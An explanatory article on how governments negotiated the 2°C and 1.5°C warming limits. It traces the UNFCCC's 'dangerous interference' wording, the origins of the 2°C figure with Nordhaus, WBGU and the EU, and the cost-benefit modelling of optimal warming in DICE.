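# The 2°C and 1.5°C climate limits: how governments negotiated a tolerated level of global risk

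## What did governments promise to prevent?

The 2°C and 1.5°C limits are the two levels of global warming that almost all the world's governments have agreed to try not to exceed. Both are measured from the pre-industrial level, in practice the average temperature from 1850 to 1900. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments combined the limits into a single goal, to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They made that agreement under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, in which they had promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without deciding how much interference was dangerous.

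Carbon dioxide, methane and other greenhouse gases trap heat near the Earth's surface. This natural effect probably keeps the planet warm enough to live on, but human emissions have raised the concentration of these gases in the air, and the planet has warmed. *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, a 2008 note by the international lawyer Boisson de Chazournes for the UN's legal library, describes how governments responded after scientists began warning them in the mid-1980s. The UN General Assembly set up a negotiating committee in December 1990, and more than 140 states took part. They finished in under seventeen months, in time for the Rio de Janeiro summit of June 1992.

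The states agreed that they needed a treaty but on little else. Most rich countries wanted to cut global emissions but could not agree by how much. The United States accepted a treaty in principle but refused any obligation to cut emissions. Developing countries insisted that the treaty must not obstruct their growth, but their other interests differed. Oil exporters feared losing revenue, while small islands and low-lying coastal states formed an alliance because rising seas threatened them.

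### Article 2 and its three tests

Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* sets the treaty's objective, which is to stabilize the concentrations of greenhouse gases in the air at a level low enough to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". "Anthropogenic" means caused by people. Under the same article, states should reach that level soon enough to meet three conditions.

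The first is that ecosystems can "adapt naturally to climate change". This depends mostly on how fast the climate changes, since a forest can shift its range only as fast as its trees can seed new ground. "Naturally" suggests that ecosystems should not need human help to adapt. The second is that "food production is not threatened". The drafters did not specify whose food, so it is unclear whether a collapse of harvests in one region would count if the world total held steady.

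The third test is that economic development can "proceed in a sustainable manner". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published science for governments, called this a "double-edged sword" in its report on cutting emissions, IPCC (2007). Warming can damage development, and so can expensive measures to stop it. Governments can therefore cite the clause to argue for either faster or slower emissions cuts.

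### How negotiators arrived at the wording

The fullest account of the drafting is Oppenheimer and Petsonk's *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, which draws on the negotiating record and interviews with participants. It describes two kinds of target that were competing in the late 1980s. A 1988 conference in Toronto proposed one based on politics and cost, calling on industrial countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. The other was based on the environment. Expert advisers to three international scientific and UN bodies looked at how fast forests and coastlines could adjust, and proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. They later added limits on total warming, including 2°C.

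The Dutch government took up the environmental approach. It proposed at a ministerial conference in Noordwijk in November 1989 that states stabilize greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would keep climate change within "tolerable limits", and that the IPCC report on how to do so. Most delegations accepted this. Some wanted an assurance that economies would not suffer, and the conference added one. The Noordwijk declaration contained all three of the later tests.

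The Austrian delegation introduced the word "dangerous" a year later, at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva. Austria had hosted the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. Its delegates knew that neither that treaty nor the 1987 Montreal Protocol contained a measurable long-term objective for the atmosphere that would constrain later bargaining over interim cuts. They were determined to put one in the climate treaty. They could also move faster than the Dutch, who had to coordinate with the rest of the European Community.

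In 1991 Austria proposed to the treaty negotiators a concentration level "which minimizes risks to ecosystems", but the final text kept the Geneva phrase. Unlike a promise to minimize risk, which has no clear point at which states have done enough, a promise to prevent danger implies that some interference is not dangerous and that states may tolerate it.

The treaty described the danger in qualitative terms, which let all the states sign. Oppenheimer and Petsonk write that the drafters deferred both the numerical limit and the timetable. States that could not agree on the size of near-term cuts were unlikely to agree on a number that could be used to calculate them. Even the treaty's near-term target, under which industrial countries would "aim" to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, was voluntary at the insistence of the United States.

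Governments chose to limit concentrations rather than temperature partly because the available research results were for concentrations. Early climate studies mostly examined the effects of doubling carbon dioxide and holding it there, and scientists did not publish full simulations with emissions changing over time until 1988. Congress had also made it US policy in 1987 to stabilize or reduce concentrations over the long term, and US negotiators brought the idea to the international meetings.

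Stabilizing concentrations is also far harder than stabilizing emissions, and politicians confused the two throughout the negotiations. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so steady emissions keep raising its concentration. The IPCC calculated in 1990 that holding the concentration at that year's level would require cutting emissions by 60 per cent or more.

Looking back, Oppenheimer and Petsonk saw practical merits in the choice of greenhouse gas concentrations. Concentrations fluctuate less around their trend than temperature does, and they rise before the warming they cause, so they give earlier notice. Global average temperature, though it seems closer to the harm people feel, does not describe the local climates that cause the damage. Governments still later set their limits in degrees.

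The drafting did not settle whether danger should be defined in purely economic terms. A former US negotiator told Oppenheimer and Petsonk that those who wanted this definition had "lost", because the final Article 2 did not require calculating costs. Language on cost-effectiveness went into the convention's list of principles instead. The lawyer Daniel Bodansky, in a 1993 commentary, read the text as neutral: if people can adapt to a change, the change might count as benign. Oppenheimer and Petsonk concluded that it was unclear which method the parties meant to use to decide what was dangerous. In the published version of their study, *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, specific examples of dangerous change pointed to limits from 1 to 4°C of warming.

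### Who decides, and how

The states that have joined the convention, called its parties, meet every year as the Conference of the Parties (COP), the convention's highest body. The COP reviews whether commitments are adequate and decides how to carry out the treaty, so any agreed meaning of "dangerous" has to come from it.

The parties have never agreed on how the COP should vote. The draft rules of procedure, which the secretariat circulated as the UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996), put rule 42, on voting, in square brackets to mark it as disputed. In one version of the rule, states would try for consensus and, if that failed, decide most matters by a two-thirds majority. In the other, every matter of substance would need consensus, and only financial decisions could go to a vote. The first COP, in 1995, could not adopt the rules, as the UNFCCC recalled two years later,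 and it applied the draft without rule 42. COP30 did the same thirty years later, according to the UNFCCC.

The climate talks have no voting rule, so substantive decisions are made by consensus. *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023), a paper on consensus in the talks, explains that delegates have often taken consensus to mean that nobody openly objects. The Energy Mix, a climate news site, attributes the lack of voting to the efforts of oil producers such as Saudi Arabia and says it gives every country a de facto veto.

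In November 2026, the veto blocked the main political text of COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye. Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Murat Kurum, heard objections from the floor and declared the text not adopted. Radhika Chatterjee and Hilary Kung of the Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries, blame the European Union. Their article, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), reports that the EU had threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. So both ambitious and reluctant states can use the veto. The conference also failed to agree on an agenda item about decision-making itself and deferred it to the next COP.

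Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988 to tell governments what the research shows. It has no vote on the limits and has consistently declined to name a dangerous level of warming. Its overall summary, IPCC (2007), states that deciding what is dangerous "involves value judgements" and that science can support the decision. According to the volume on impacts, IPCC (2007), scientists assess which impacts go with which levels of warming, and policy-makers then judge which of those impacts, at which likelihoods, are serious enough to count as dangerous. Their answer may change as knowledge, values and political priorities change.

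The panel's main aid to that judgement is its 2001 grouping of the risks into five "reasons for concern": threats to unique ecosystems and species, more extreme weather, losses concentrated in particular regions, losses to the world as a whole, and abrupt large-scale changes such as the breakup of an ice sheet. The categories help governments compare kinds of harm but do not rank them.

### How scientists count warming

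A statement such as "the world has warmed by 1.4°C" compares the present with the 1850–1900 average. The recent temperature also needs to be averaged over a long period, because temperatures vary from year to year. El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, can raise the global temperature for a year or so. The 1.5°C and 2°C levels therefore refer to warming sustained over a long period, typically twenty years, according to the World Meteorological Organization's announcement *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead*. At COP27 in 2022, the parties likewise noted in a draft decision that progress on the goal "is assessed over a period of decades" (UNFCCC, 2022).

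This is why a hot year can pass 1.5°C without breaching the limit. The warmest year on record, 2024, reached about 1.55°C (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025*, 2025). The European weather centre ECMWF found that 2023–2025 was the first three-year period to average above 1.5°C (Insurance Journal, *2025 Among World's Three Hottest Years on Record*, 2026). Forecasters expect each year from 2026 to 2030 to be between 1.3 and 1.9°C above the baseline (UN News, 2026), so individual years may fall on either side of 1.5°C.

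According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office, a month above 1.5°C reflects weather, a year is an early signal, five years are growing evidence, and a twenty-year average above 1.5°C means the world has reached the Paris threshold. A twenty-year average centred on 2030 will not be complete until about 2040, so scientists have to rely on trends and forecasts to judge sooner whether the world has reached the threshold. POST expects sustained warming of 1.5°C in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

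### Limit, probability and tolerated harm

Public discussion tends to run together three things that need separate answers.

A limit is a physical quantity, such as 2°C of long-term warming. The probability of exceeding it depends on how much people emit and how strongly the climate responds, and nobody knows the strength of that response exactly. The IPCC's work on emission scenarios, IPCC (2007), describes significant uncertainty both in how concentrations affect temperature and in how temperature affects damage. Two governments can therefore accept the same 2°C limit but disagree about how much the world may emit, if one is content with a 50% chance of staying below it and the other wants a 90% chance.

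Which harm people judge tolerable is a separate question, because damage begins below the limit. Anyone who accepts a limit of 2°C also accepts, at least implicitly, the damage that occurs at 1.9°C. When the 2025 figures came out, Samantha Burgess of ECMWF said that "1.5 C is not a cliff edge" and added that every fraction of a degree matters.

Oppenheimer and Petsonk compared two dangers that show how hard that judgement is. Mass bleaching was already killing coral reefs, and another degree or two could make it permanent. But the economic losses would fall mainly on tourism and fishing in certain places, perhaps too narrowly for the whole world to accept them as the definition of danger. The breakup of the West Antarctic ice sheet would be a far greater disaster, but its timing and trigger were very uncertain. Estimates at the time of the warming around Antarctica needed to trigger it ranged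 from about 2 to about 10°C above 1990, and estimates of when it would start ranged from a century to millennia away. Some researchers responded to such uncertainty by setting the limit at the lowest plausible threshold. Choosing a limit this way means deciding what probability of disaster to tolerate, which can't be done by measurement alone.

### Timeline, 1992–2026

- May–June 1992: Governments adopt the Framework Convention in New York and open it for signature in Rio de Janeiro.
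- March 1994: The convention enters into force.
- 1995: The first COP meets, fails to agree on a voting rule, and opens talks on stronger commitments for industrial countries.
- 1997: The Kyoto Protocol sets binding emission budgets for industrial countries, on average about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008–2012.
- 2005: The leaders of the EU's 25 member states agree that warming should not exceed 2°C, as recorded in the 2007 mitigation report, IPCC (2007).
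- 2010: The parties adopt the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and agree to review it periodically, according to the UNFCCC's *Periodic Review*.
- 2015: The Paris Agreement sets the goal of well below 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C.
- 2022: COP27 and the leaders of the G7 and G20 groups of large economies commit explicitly to 1.5°C, as the climate campaigner Wendel Trio describes.
- 2024: The annual global temperature reaches about 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level.
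- November 2026: COP31 ends without adopting the Antalya Pact, whose draft covered the 1.5°C goal.

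## Where did 2°C come from?

### An economist's first approximation

The 2°C figure appeared well before the 1992 treaty. In 1975 William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, used a model of the world's energy supply to calculate the lowest cost of keeping carbon dioxide below a ceiling. He knew of no earlier attempt to suggest a ceiling, so he had to choose one himself. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (Nordhaus, 1975), he proposed as a first approximation that the gas should not push the climate outside its normal long-term range.

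He reasoned from past climate. Global temperature had varied by roughly 5°C between ice ages and warm periods, and the 1970s were already near the warm end, so another 2 or 3°C would take it beyond anything in the last several hundred thousand years.

This argument relies on the historical temperature range, not on an estimate of damage. Nordhaus had sketched the chain from energy use through emissions, concentrations and climate to the effects on people, but he modelled it only as far as concentrations because the later links were too uncertain. A temperature outside the historical range is unfamiliar, which is a reason for caution, but the range alone does not show how much harm 2°C would do or how much worse 3°C would be.

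Nordhaus capped the carbon dioxide concentration in his model at a doubling. Studies at the time suggested that this would warm the world by between 0.6 and 2.4°C, keeping temperatures within the historical range. He also argued that the oceans would absorb much of the gas once people stopped burning fossil fuels, and that people could remove carbon dioxide from the air if its effects turned out worse than expected. Under this ceiling, the cheapest plan in his model required no emissions cuts until the 25-year period centred on 2020. He called his way of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory" and was not certain he had even judged correctly whether the concentration should rise or fall.

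Nordhaus repeated the remark about 2 or 3°C in 1977. Carlo and Julia Jaeger of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research call it "perhaps the first suggestion to use two degrees as a critical limit", as cited in *Two degrees* (2014), a history of the target by the climate news site Carbon Brief. But Nordhaus gave a range, and he measured it from the temperature of the 1970s. The world had already warmed a little by then, so his 2°C was somewhat more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level.

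The link he made between 2°C and a doubling of carbon dioxide outlasted his reasons for it. Climate scientists compare their models by calculating climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius put it at 4°C in 1910, and later studies settled on a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. In *2°C*, a study of how the number passed between scientists and officials, Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011) argue that the prominence of climate sensitivity encouraged people to think of climate policy as setting a global thermostat. Because 2°C lay within the range, people often mentioned it alongside a doubling, or about 550 parts per million (ppm).

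### Two limits from expert advisers

The expert advisers who had proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade belonged to the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Cointe and colleagues cite the geographer Samuel Randalls, who says the idea of 2°C as the most warming the world should accept emerged internationally at the group's 1987 conference in Bellagio, Italy. Soon afterwards, Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart proposed a climate strategy consisting of "a goal, a route and a start". They sorted levels of warming like the colours of a traffic light and put the threshold of danger at 2°C. Cointe and colleagues regard the figure as a more or less arbitrary choice to illustrate the method, as it had largely been for Nordhaus, though Vellinga and Swart attached it to a plan for governments.

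The group's fullest statement was *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990), an edited report that the Stockholm Environment Institute published. The authors and outside reviewers discussed the contributions at a workshop in Rotterdam in April 1990, where the participants agreed on the recommended targets and wrote the executive summary.

They proposed two limits on warming, 1°C and 2°C. Above 1°C, they warned in a passage quoted by Carbon Brief, the climate might respond in "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear" ways that could damage ecosystems extensively. They called 2°C an upper limit, beyond which they expected "the risks of grave damage to ecosystems, and of non-linear responses" to increase rapidly, in a passage later quoted by the IPCC. They presented 2°C as the riskier of the two limits, not as a safe level. Governments took up only the 2°C limit,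 and warming has since passed 1°C.

Unlike Nordhaus's reasoning, this concerns how ecosystems and the climate might respond to warming. The participants knew the evidence was thin. They wrote that uncertainty was a reason to review the targets periodically and adjust them, not an excuse for inaction. The institute, which published the report, now describes it as "the key source" of the 2°C target. The institute is judging its own work, but the report did recommend 2°C as a limit, which Nordhaus had not.

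### How the German council calculated its limit

The most explicit derivation came from the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), which advises the German government. The first COP was about to meet in Berlin, and the council wanted to turn Article 2 into a number from which governments could calculate emissions. In *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), the council first decided what burden people and nature could tolerate, then calculated which emissions would keep the burden within that limit. Earlier studies had assumed an emissions path and calculated the resulting warming.

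It adopted two principles, "preservation of creation" and the avoidance of unreasonable costs. The first produced the temperature limit, in three steps:

1. The coldest global average of the last ice age was 10.4°C, and the warmest of the Eemian, the warm period before it, was 16.1°C. The council took this as the range that had shaped today's environment.
2. It widened the range by 0.5°C at each end, which gave a tolerable window from 9.9 to 16.6°C.
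3. It put the global average in 1995 at 15.3°C, so 1.3°C remained before the world reached the top of the window.

The council's later restatement, WBGU (2003), gives the same limit relative to the pre-industrial level. The warmest period was 1.5°C above that level, and the council chose to add a margin of 0.5°C, which makes 2°C. The natural range alone would have produced a limit of 1.5°C.

The council changed its reasons for the margin. In 1995 it wrote that it had set the window as generously as possible to avoid overstating the cuts governments would need to make. In 2003 it explained the extra half degree as an allowance for people's improved ability to adapt. Either reason might justify some margin, but neither explains why it should be 0.5°C.

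The first step is also incomplete, because the Eemian ended long before people farmed or built cities. It shows that life on Earth can survive a climate 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial one, but not that billions of people could live through the change without severe losses.

The second principle concerned cost. Economists the council consulted thought that climate costs of 3 to 5 per cent of the world's annual output for decades would seriously disrupt society. The council set the maximum at 5 per cent. For comparison, West Germany was then transferring about 5 per cent of its national output to the former East Germany each year.

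The council used economic estimates to limit the rate of warming, rather than to check the temperature limit. Most studies estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide, with warming of just under 0.2°C per decade, would cost 1 to 2 per cent of world output. Those studies left out droughts, floods and storms, and the possibility that climate change would worsen other problems such as soil degradation. The council judged that including these could raise the cost of warming at 0.2°C per decade to 5 per cent of world output, and it made this rate of warming the maximum. It called its assumptions about costs an "educated guess".

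The council set the cost of temperatures outside the window to infinity, so the cost test could not have shown that 2°C was too strict or too lax.

The council also assumed that adaptation would become harder as the temperature approached the limit. Within the last degree, the permitted rate of warming is

0.2 × √(16.6 − T) °C per decade,

where T is the global average temperature in degrees Celsius. With a quarter of a degree left, the rate falls to 0.1°C per decade, and at the limit it is zero. The council estimated that the world was warming at about 0.07°C per decade in 1995.

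In what it described as a thought experiment, the council then calculated what emissions would keep the climate within the window. Total future emissions would have to stay below roughly 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon, and annual emissions would have to fall almost to zero over several centuries. If emissions kept growing as before, the world would reach the edge of the window in less than thirty years and then have to cut emissions by about 40 per cent within a few years. The council recommended starting sooner, with cuts of just under 1 per cent a year for more than 150 years.

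In 2003 the council tried to derive the limit from estimates of damage instead. Drawing on published studies, it estimated that warming of up to 1°C would shift up to 10 per cent of the world's ecosystem area from one type to another, that 1 to 2°C would shift up to 15–20 per cent, and that more than 2°C would shift over 20 per cent. It considered the loss of 20 to 30 per cent of any large ecosystem type dangerous, so it reaffirmed 2°C. The council acknowledged that the studies did not allow a straightforward calculation and that it had relied on expert judgement. By then it had been recommending 2°C for eight years and the limit was already European policy, which may have influenced that judgement.

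### What the European Union adopted

In June 1996 the environment ministers of the European Union became the first political body to endorse the limit. They included Angela Merkel of Germany, whose government the WBGU advised, and John Gummer of the United Kingdom. They declared that the world should warm by no more than 2°C from its pre-industrial temperature, and that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 ppm should "therefore" guide efforts to cut emissions.

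That "therefore" does not hold up well. The IPCC uses a simple formula for the eventual warming from a given concentration of carbon dioxide:

warming = S × log₂(C / 280),

where C is the concentration in ppm, 280 is the pre-industrial concentration, and S is the climate sensitivity. At 550 ppm the logarithm is about 0.97, because 550 is almost exactly double 280. If S is 3°C, the eventual warming is about 2.9°C. The table gives the result for other values of S.

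| Climate sensitivity (S) | Eventual warming at 450 ppm | Eventual warming at 550 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 1.0°C | 1.5°C |
| 2°C | 1.4°C | 1.9°C |
| 3°C | 2.1°C | 2.9°C |
| 4.5°C | 3.1°C | 4.4°C |

A concentration of 550 ppm keeps warming to 2°C only if the climate sensitivity is about 2°C or less. In 1996 that was near the bottom of the accepted range, and the usual best guess was between 2.5 and 3°C. If the sensitivity is 3°C, staying within 2°C means keeping the concentration below about 445 ppm. The ministers wrote "lower than 550", which left room for stricter action, but a government that took 550 ppm as its guide would probably have exceeded 2°C by a wide margin.

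The formula also counts only carbon dioxide, although methane and other gases add to the warming. The IPCC allowed for this in 2001. In a passage quoted by Cointe and colleagues, it treated the European target as roughly equivalent to 450 ppm of carbon dioxide, or 550 ppm of carbon dioxide equivalent with the other gases included. That is stricter than what the ministers wrote, but it still keeps warming within 2°C only if the climate sensitivity is about 2°C. WBGU's 2003 scenarios gave a similar result. At 450 ppm, they stayed within 2°C only if the sensitivity was no higher than 2°C. At 400 ppm, they stayed within 2°C with a sensitivity of up to 2.4 to 2.9°C, depending on what happened to the other gases.

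In 1975, when estimates of climate sensitivity were low, Nordhaus paired 2°C of warming with a doubling of atmospheric CO2. By 1996 scientists expected a doubling to cause more warming, but EU environment ministers still paired it with 2°C.

### From Europe to the G8

European governments then said little about 2°C for almost a decade. Negotiators were working on the Kyoto Protocol, which set no long-term goal. Governments returned to the question when they had to decide what would follow the protocol. EU heads of government confirmed 2°C in March 2005, and the European Commission noted that the objective still had to be "translated into policy terms". In March 2007 the heads of government reaffirmed it and committed to cutting EU emissions by 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020, or by 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable cuts.

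At first the EU had little support for its 2°C proposal. Cointe and colleagues found that only the small island states responded to it in the UN talks of 2005 to 2007, and they called it inadequate. The United States opposed any such number. When Merkel, by then German chancellor, put 2°C into draft conclusions for a G8 summit, American diplomats reportedly struck it out, according to Carbon Brief, which dates the episode to 2008.

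The US position changed with the Obama administration. In July 2009 the G8 leaders, meeting in L'Aquila, Italy, recognized the view that warming ought not to exceed 2°C and supported halving global emissions by 2050. A day later the Major Economies Forum, which brought together the EU and sixteen countries including China, India and the United States, recognized the same view but did not adopt the emissions goal. The large developing economies therefore accepted the temperature limit without the emissions goal that would have given it practical consequences.

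Both groups described 2°C as a scientific view, and the Copenhagen Accord of December 2009 used similar words. Cointe and colleagues object that scientists had never clearly stated that the world should limit warming to 2°C. This goes too far, since the 1990 workshop and the WBGU had both recommended that limit, although the IPCC had not. Governments had adopted the number partly on the advice of scientists, and in 2001 the IPCC reported it as a political choice by the EU.

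### Why a rough number succeeded

In a 2007 evaluation of the European 2°C target, the economist Richard Tol argued that the official case for it rested on thin arguments, poor methods and selective citation of a few studies. Cost-benefit analyses, which did recommend specific levels, favoured weaker targets. He also showed that different groups had quoted the number at about the same time for different reasons, until the many citations made it look better established than it was.

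The documents support much of this. Nordhaus offered 2 or 3°C as a rough boundary, the German council chose to add half a degree, and the ministers paired the limit with a concentration that probably would not have achieved it. Tol's appeal to cost-benefit analysis is weaker. WBGU objected that such studies usually ignored or undervalued losses that have no market price, such as damage to ecosystems, and left out sudden large changes in the climate. These omissions tend to make the recommended level of warming too high.

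Carlo and Julia Jaeger, who traced the same history in a 2011 article, concluded that the lack of a precise derivation did not matter much. They wrote that 2°C could be understood as the edge of catastrophe, the best balance of costs and benefits, or a focal point. A focal point is an option people converge on because each expects the others to choose it, even if they could not agree that it is the best one. The Jaegers preferred this third view, which does not require catastrophe to begin at 2°C and lets governments coordinate now and adjust the number later.

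Randalls likewise described 2°C as a heuristic, a rough working figure that people gradually came to treat as a target. Cointe and colleagues call it a "boundary object", a term from the sociology of science for something that different groups can use while understanding it differently. A climate modeller could treat 2°C as a result to calculate, an ecologist as a threshold for damage, and a diplomat as a measure of ambition. They could talk to one another without first agreeing on what made 2°C dangerous.

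Carbon Brief quotes Richard Betts, a scientist at the UK's Met Office, comparing the target to a speed limit. The danger of a given speed depends on the road, the weather and the driver, but authorities use judgement to set simple general limits because a separate limit for each case would be unworkable. The comparison fits how the number was chosen, but it fits enforcement less well, since a driver can see when he is speeding, whereas no single country's emissions determine whether the world exceeds 2°C.

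These accounts explain why governments could agree on a round number, but not why it should have been 2°C. If enough people had repeated 1.5°C or 2.5°C, either could also have served as a focal point. So even if the Jaegers are right about the limit's function, that does not answer Tol's complaint about its level.

Vagueness helped the 2°C target spread but also weakened it. Through the 1990s and into the 2000s, people proposed long-term goals for emissions and concentrations as well as for temperature. Oppenheimer and Petsonk pointed out that concentration targets had practical advantages. But a concentration target leads fairly directly to a quantity of emissions, which governments would then have to divide among themselves. A temperature target leaves them room to disagree about climate sensitivity and who should cut emissions. Cointe and colleagues conclude that 2°C was the most readable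 formulation on offer and "also the vaguest and the least directly binding", and it was the only one governments could agree on at Copenhagen.

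## Why set a limit instead of weighing costs against benefits?

Tol based his complaint about the European target on a rival method, cost-benefit analysis. Economists using this method estimate the damage from each level of warming and the cost of limiting warming to that level, then look for the level with the lowest total, which they call optimal warming. The alternative is to decide first which outcomes are unacceptable and then find the cheapest way to avoid them. This produces a guardrail, a limit that governments must not cross but within which they may choose freely.

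### A toy example

Invented numbers show how the first method works. Suppose that the world would warm by 4°C if nobody cut emissions, that warming of T degrees does damage worth 0.25T² per cent of world output, and that holding warming to T costs 0.5(4 − T)² per cent of output. These formulas describe no real economy. The total cost, as a percentage of output, is

0.25T² + 0.5(4 − T)².

At 4°C, the world spends nothing on cutting emissions and loses 4 per cent of its output to damage. At 2°C, the damage falls to 1 per cent but the cuts cost 2 per cent, so the total is 3 per cent. The total is lowest at about 2.7°C, where it is just under 2.7 per cent. At that point, preventing a little more warming would cost as much as the damage it avoided.

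If the damages double, the optimum falls to 2.0°C. If an analyst instead counts the original damages at half their value because they will come later than the costs, the optimum rises to 3.2°C. Different assumptions can therefore move the optimum by more than half a degree. But missing the original optimum by a few tenths adds little to the total of costs and damages, which is still only 2.75 per cent at 3°C.

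### How Nordhaus's model works

Nordhaus developed the best-known model of this kind, DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), around 1990 and has revised it ever since. It represents the world as one economy producing one good, which people can consume, invest or spend on cutting emissions. Emissions raise the concentration of greenhouse gases, which raises the temperature, which reduces output in later years. A computer searches for the path of investment and emissions cuts that gives people the greatest total well-being over several centuries.

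Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the 2023 version. Its damage function gives the share of output that the world loses each year at warming T:

damage = 0.003467 × T².

The estimated damage comes to 1.4 per cent of output at 2°C, 3.1 per cent at 3°C and 7.0 per cent at 4.5°C. Of the 3.1 per cent, 1.6 comes from published studies and 1.0 from a study of tipping points, large changes in the climate that are hard to reverse once they begin. The remaining 0.5 is the modellers' allowance for what the studies leave out, including lost species, extreme weather and social unrest. In an earlier working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) attached a "warning label" to the damage formula because they had fitted it to warming between 1 and 4°C.

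The cost of cutting emissions is also a share of output:

abatement cost = θ × μ^2.6,

where μ is the fraction of emissions that the world eliminates and θ is the cost of eliminating all of them. In 2020, θ was about 11 per cent of output, and the modellers assume that better technology will bring it down to 2.7 per cent by 2100. Because of the exponent, the first cuts are much cheaper than the last. Eliminating half of all emissions at 2020 prices would have cost about 1.8 per cent of output, a sixth of the cost of eliminating all of them.

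The discount rate is the rate at which the value of future goods shrinks when people compare them with goods today. In its basic form it combines two judgements:

discount rate = ρ + φ × g.

Here ρ measures how much less a person's well-being counts only because that person lives later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and φ measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer. The working paper sets ρ at 1 per cent and φ at 1.5, so if consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year, the discount rate is 4 per cent. The published version also adjusts for risk, and its discount rate starts at about 4.5 per cent and declines over time.

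Small differences in the discount rate have large effects over a century. Damage worth $100 a hundred years from now counts as about $37 today at a rate of 1 per cent, $14 at 2 per cent and $2 at 4 per cent. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the total future damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. For a tonne emitted in 2020, their estimate is $32 at a discount rate of 5 per cent, $87 at 3 per cent and $485 at 1 per cent.

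Nordhaus sets the discount rate to match what investors earn in markets. The argument for this is that money spent on cutting emissions could have gone into other investments that would also have benefited future people. One objection is that market returns reflect what living people want for themselves, and people not yet born cannot take part in the market. The moral philosopher Kelleher (2019), in *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize*, describes Nordhaus's rates as among the highest in climate economics and considers them a key reason why Nordhaus always judged the 2°C limit too strict.

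### Estimates of optimal warming since 2018

Nordhaus won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this work. The committee announced the prize on the day the IPCC published its report on 1.5°C of warming, as *The disconnect between economics and climate science* (Boyce and Hansen, 2019) points out. According to *Climate Economics Support for the UN Climate Targets* (Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues, 2020), Nordhaus thought at the time that the world should aim for 3.5°C in 2100. Exploring Economics reports that a slide from his Nobel lecture put the damages from 4°C of warming at $15 trillion and the related abatement costs at $3 trillion. The version of DICE he was using had a damage coefficient a little more than half the 2023 value and an average discount rate of 4.2 per cent.

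*Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (Glanemann, Willner and Levermann, January 2020) replaced the damage function in an older version of DICE. In the standard model, warming reduces each year's output. The new function drew on estimates by Burke and colleagues of how past temperatures had affected countries' economic growth. Slower growth compounds, so an economy that grows by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent is nearly 40 per cent smaller after a century. With a climate sensitivity of 2.9°C, the new function lowered the economically optimal warming to 2°C. With a sensitivity of 4°C, the optimum was 2.4°C, because staying below 2°C became too expensive.

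Their title expresses more certainty than their results support. When they repeated the calculation with 1,000 resampled damage functions, the median optimum was 2.1°C, but the likely range was 1.8 to 3°C. They also assumed that the historical link between temperature and growth would hold in a hotter world. But their explanation for the result does not depend much on the exact damages. The cost of limiting warming rises very steeply as the limit approaches the present level, so once damages are fairly large, increasing them by half barely changes the optimum.

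Hänsel and colleagues recalibrated how carbon and heat move through the climate system in Nordhaus's DICE model, revised its damage estimates, and replaced his discounting with the range of expert views on what one generation owes another. Optimal warming was 2°C or less under about three-quarters of those views, and 1.5°C or less under a third. People who accept the same science and damage estimates can therefore still disagree about the optimum because they weigh future people's interests differently.

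Nordhaus's own estimate of optimal warming in 2100 has also fallen, to 2.6°C in DICE-2023. For that version, Barrage and Nordhaus almost doubled the damages, lowered the discount rate and allowed the model to cut gases such as methane as well as industrial carbon dioxide. They measure warming from 1765, so their temperatures are slightly higher than conventional ones. The table shows their main results.

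| Policy | Warming in 2100 | Damage in 2100 (share of output) | Gain over current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 3.6°C | 4.4% | – |
| National pledges of 2022, extended | about 3°C | 3.1% | $85 trillion |
| Cost-benefit optimum | 2.6°C | 2.3% | $120 trillion |
| 2°C limit | 2°C | 1.4% | $107 trillion |

The gains are present values, meaning the modellers discounted future consumption to today's terms. The 2°C limit passes the cost-benefit test outright if the discount rate is 2 per cent, or if damages at 3°C are 9 per cent of output instead of 3.1 per cent. Barrage and Nordhaus took the higher damage figure from a review by other economists. They have reservations about its methods but call it a reasonable, more pessimistic reading of the evidence.

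A month after Barrage and Nordhaus published these results, researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a far higher damage estimate in *Nature*. According to Fergana News, a Central Asian news site, they estimated that warming would cut world output by 19 per cent by 2050 and 62 per cent by 2100, compared with a world without warming. These figures were three times higher than earlier ones. The headline cost was $38 trillion a year by 2049, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025).

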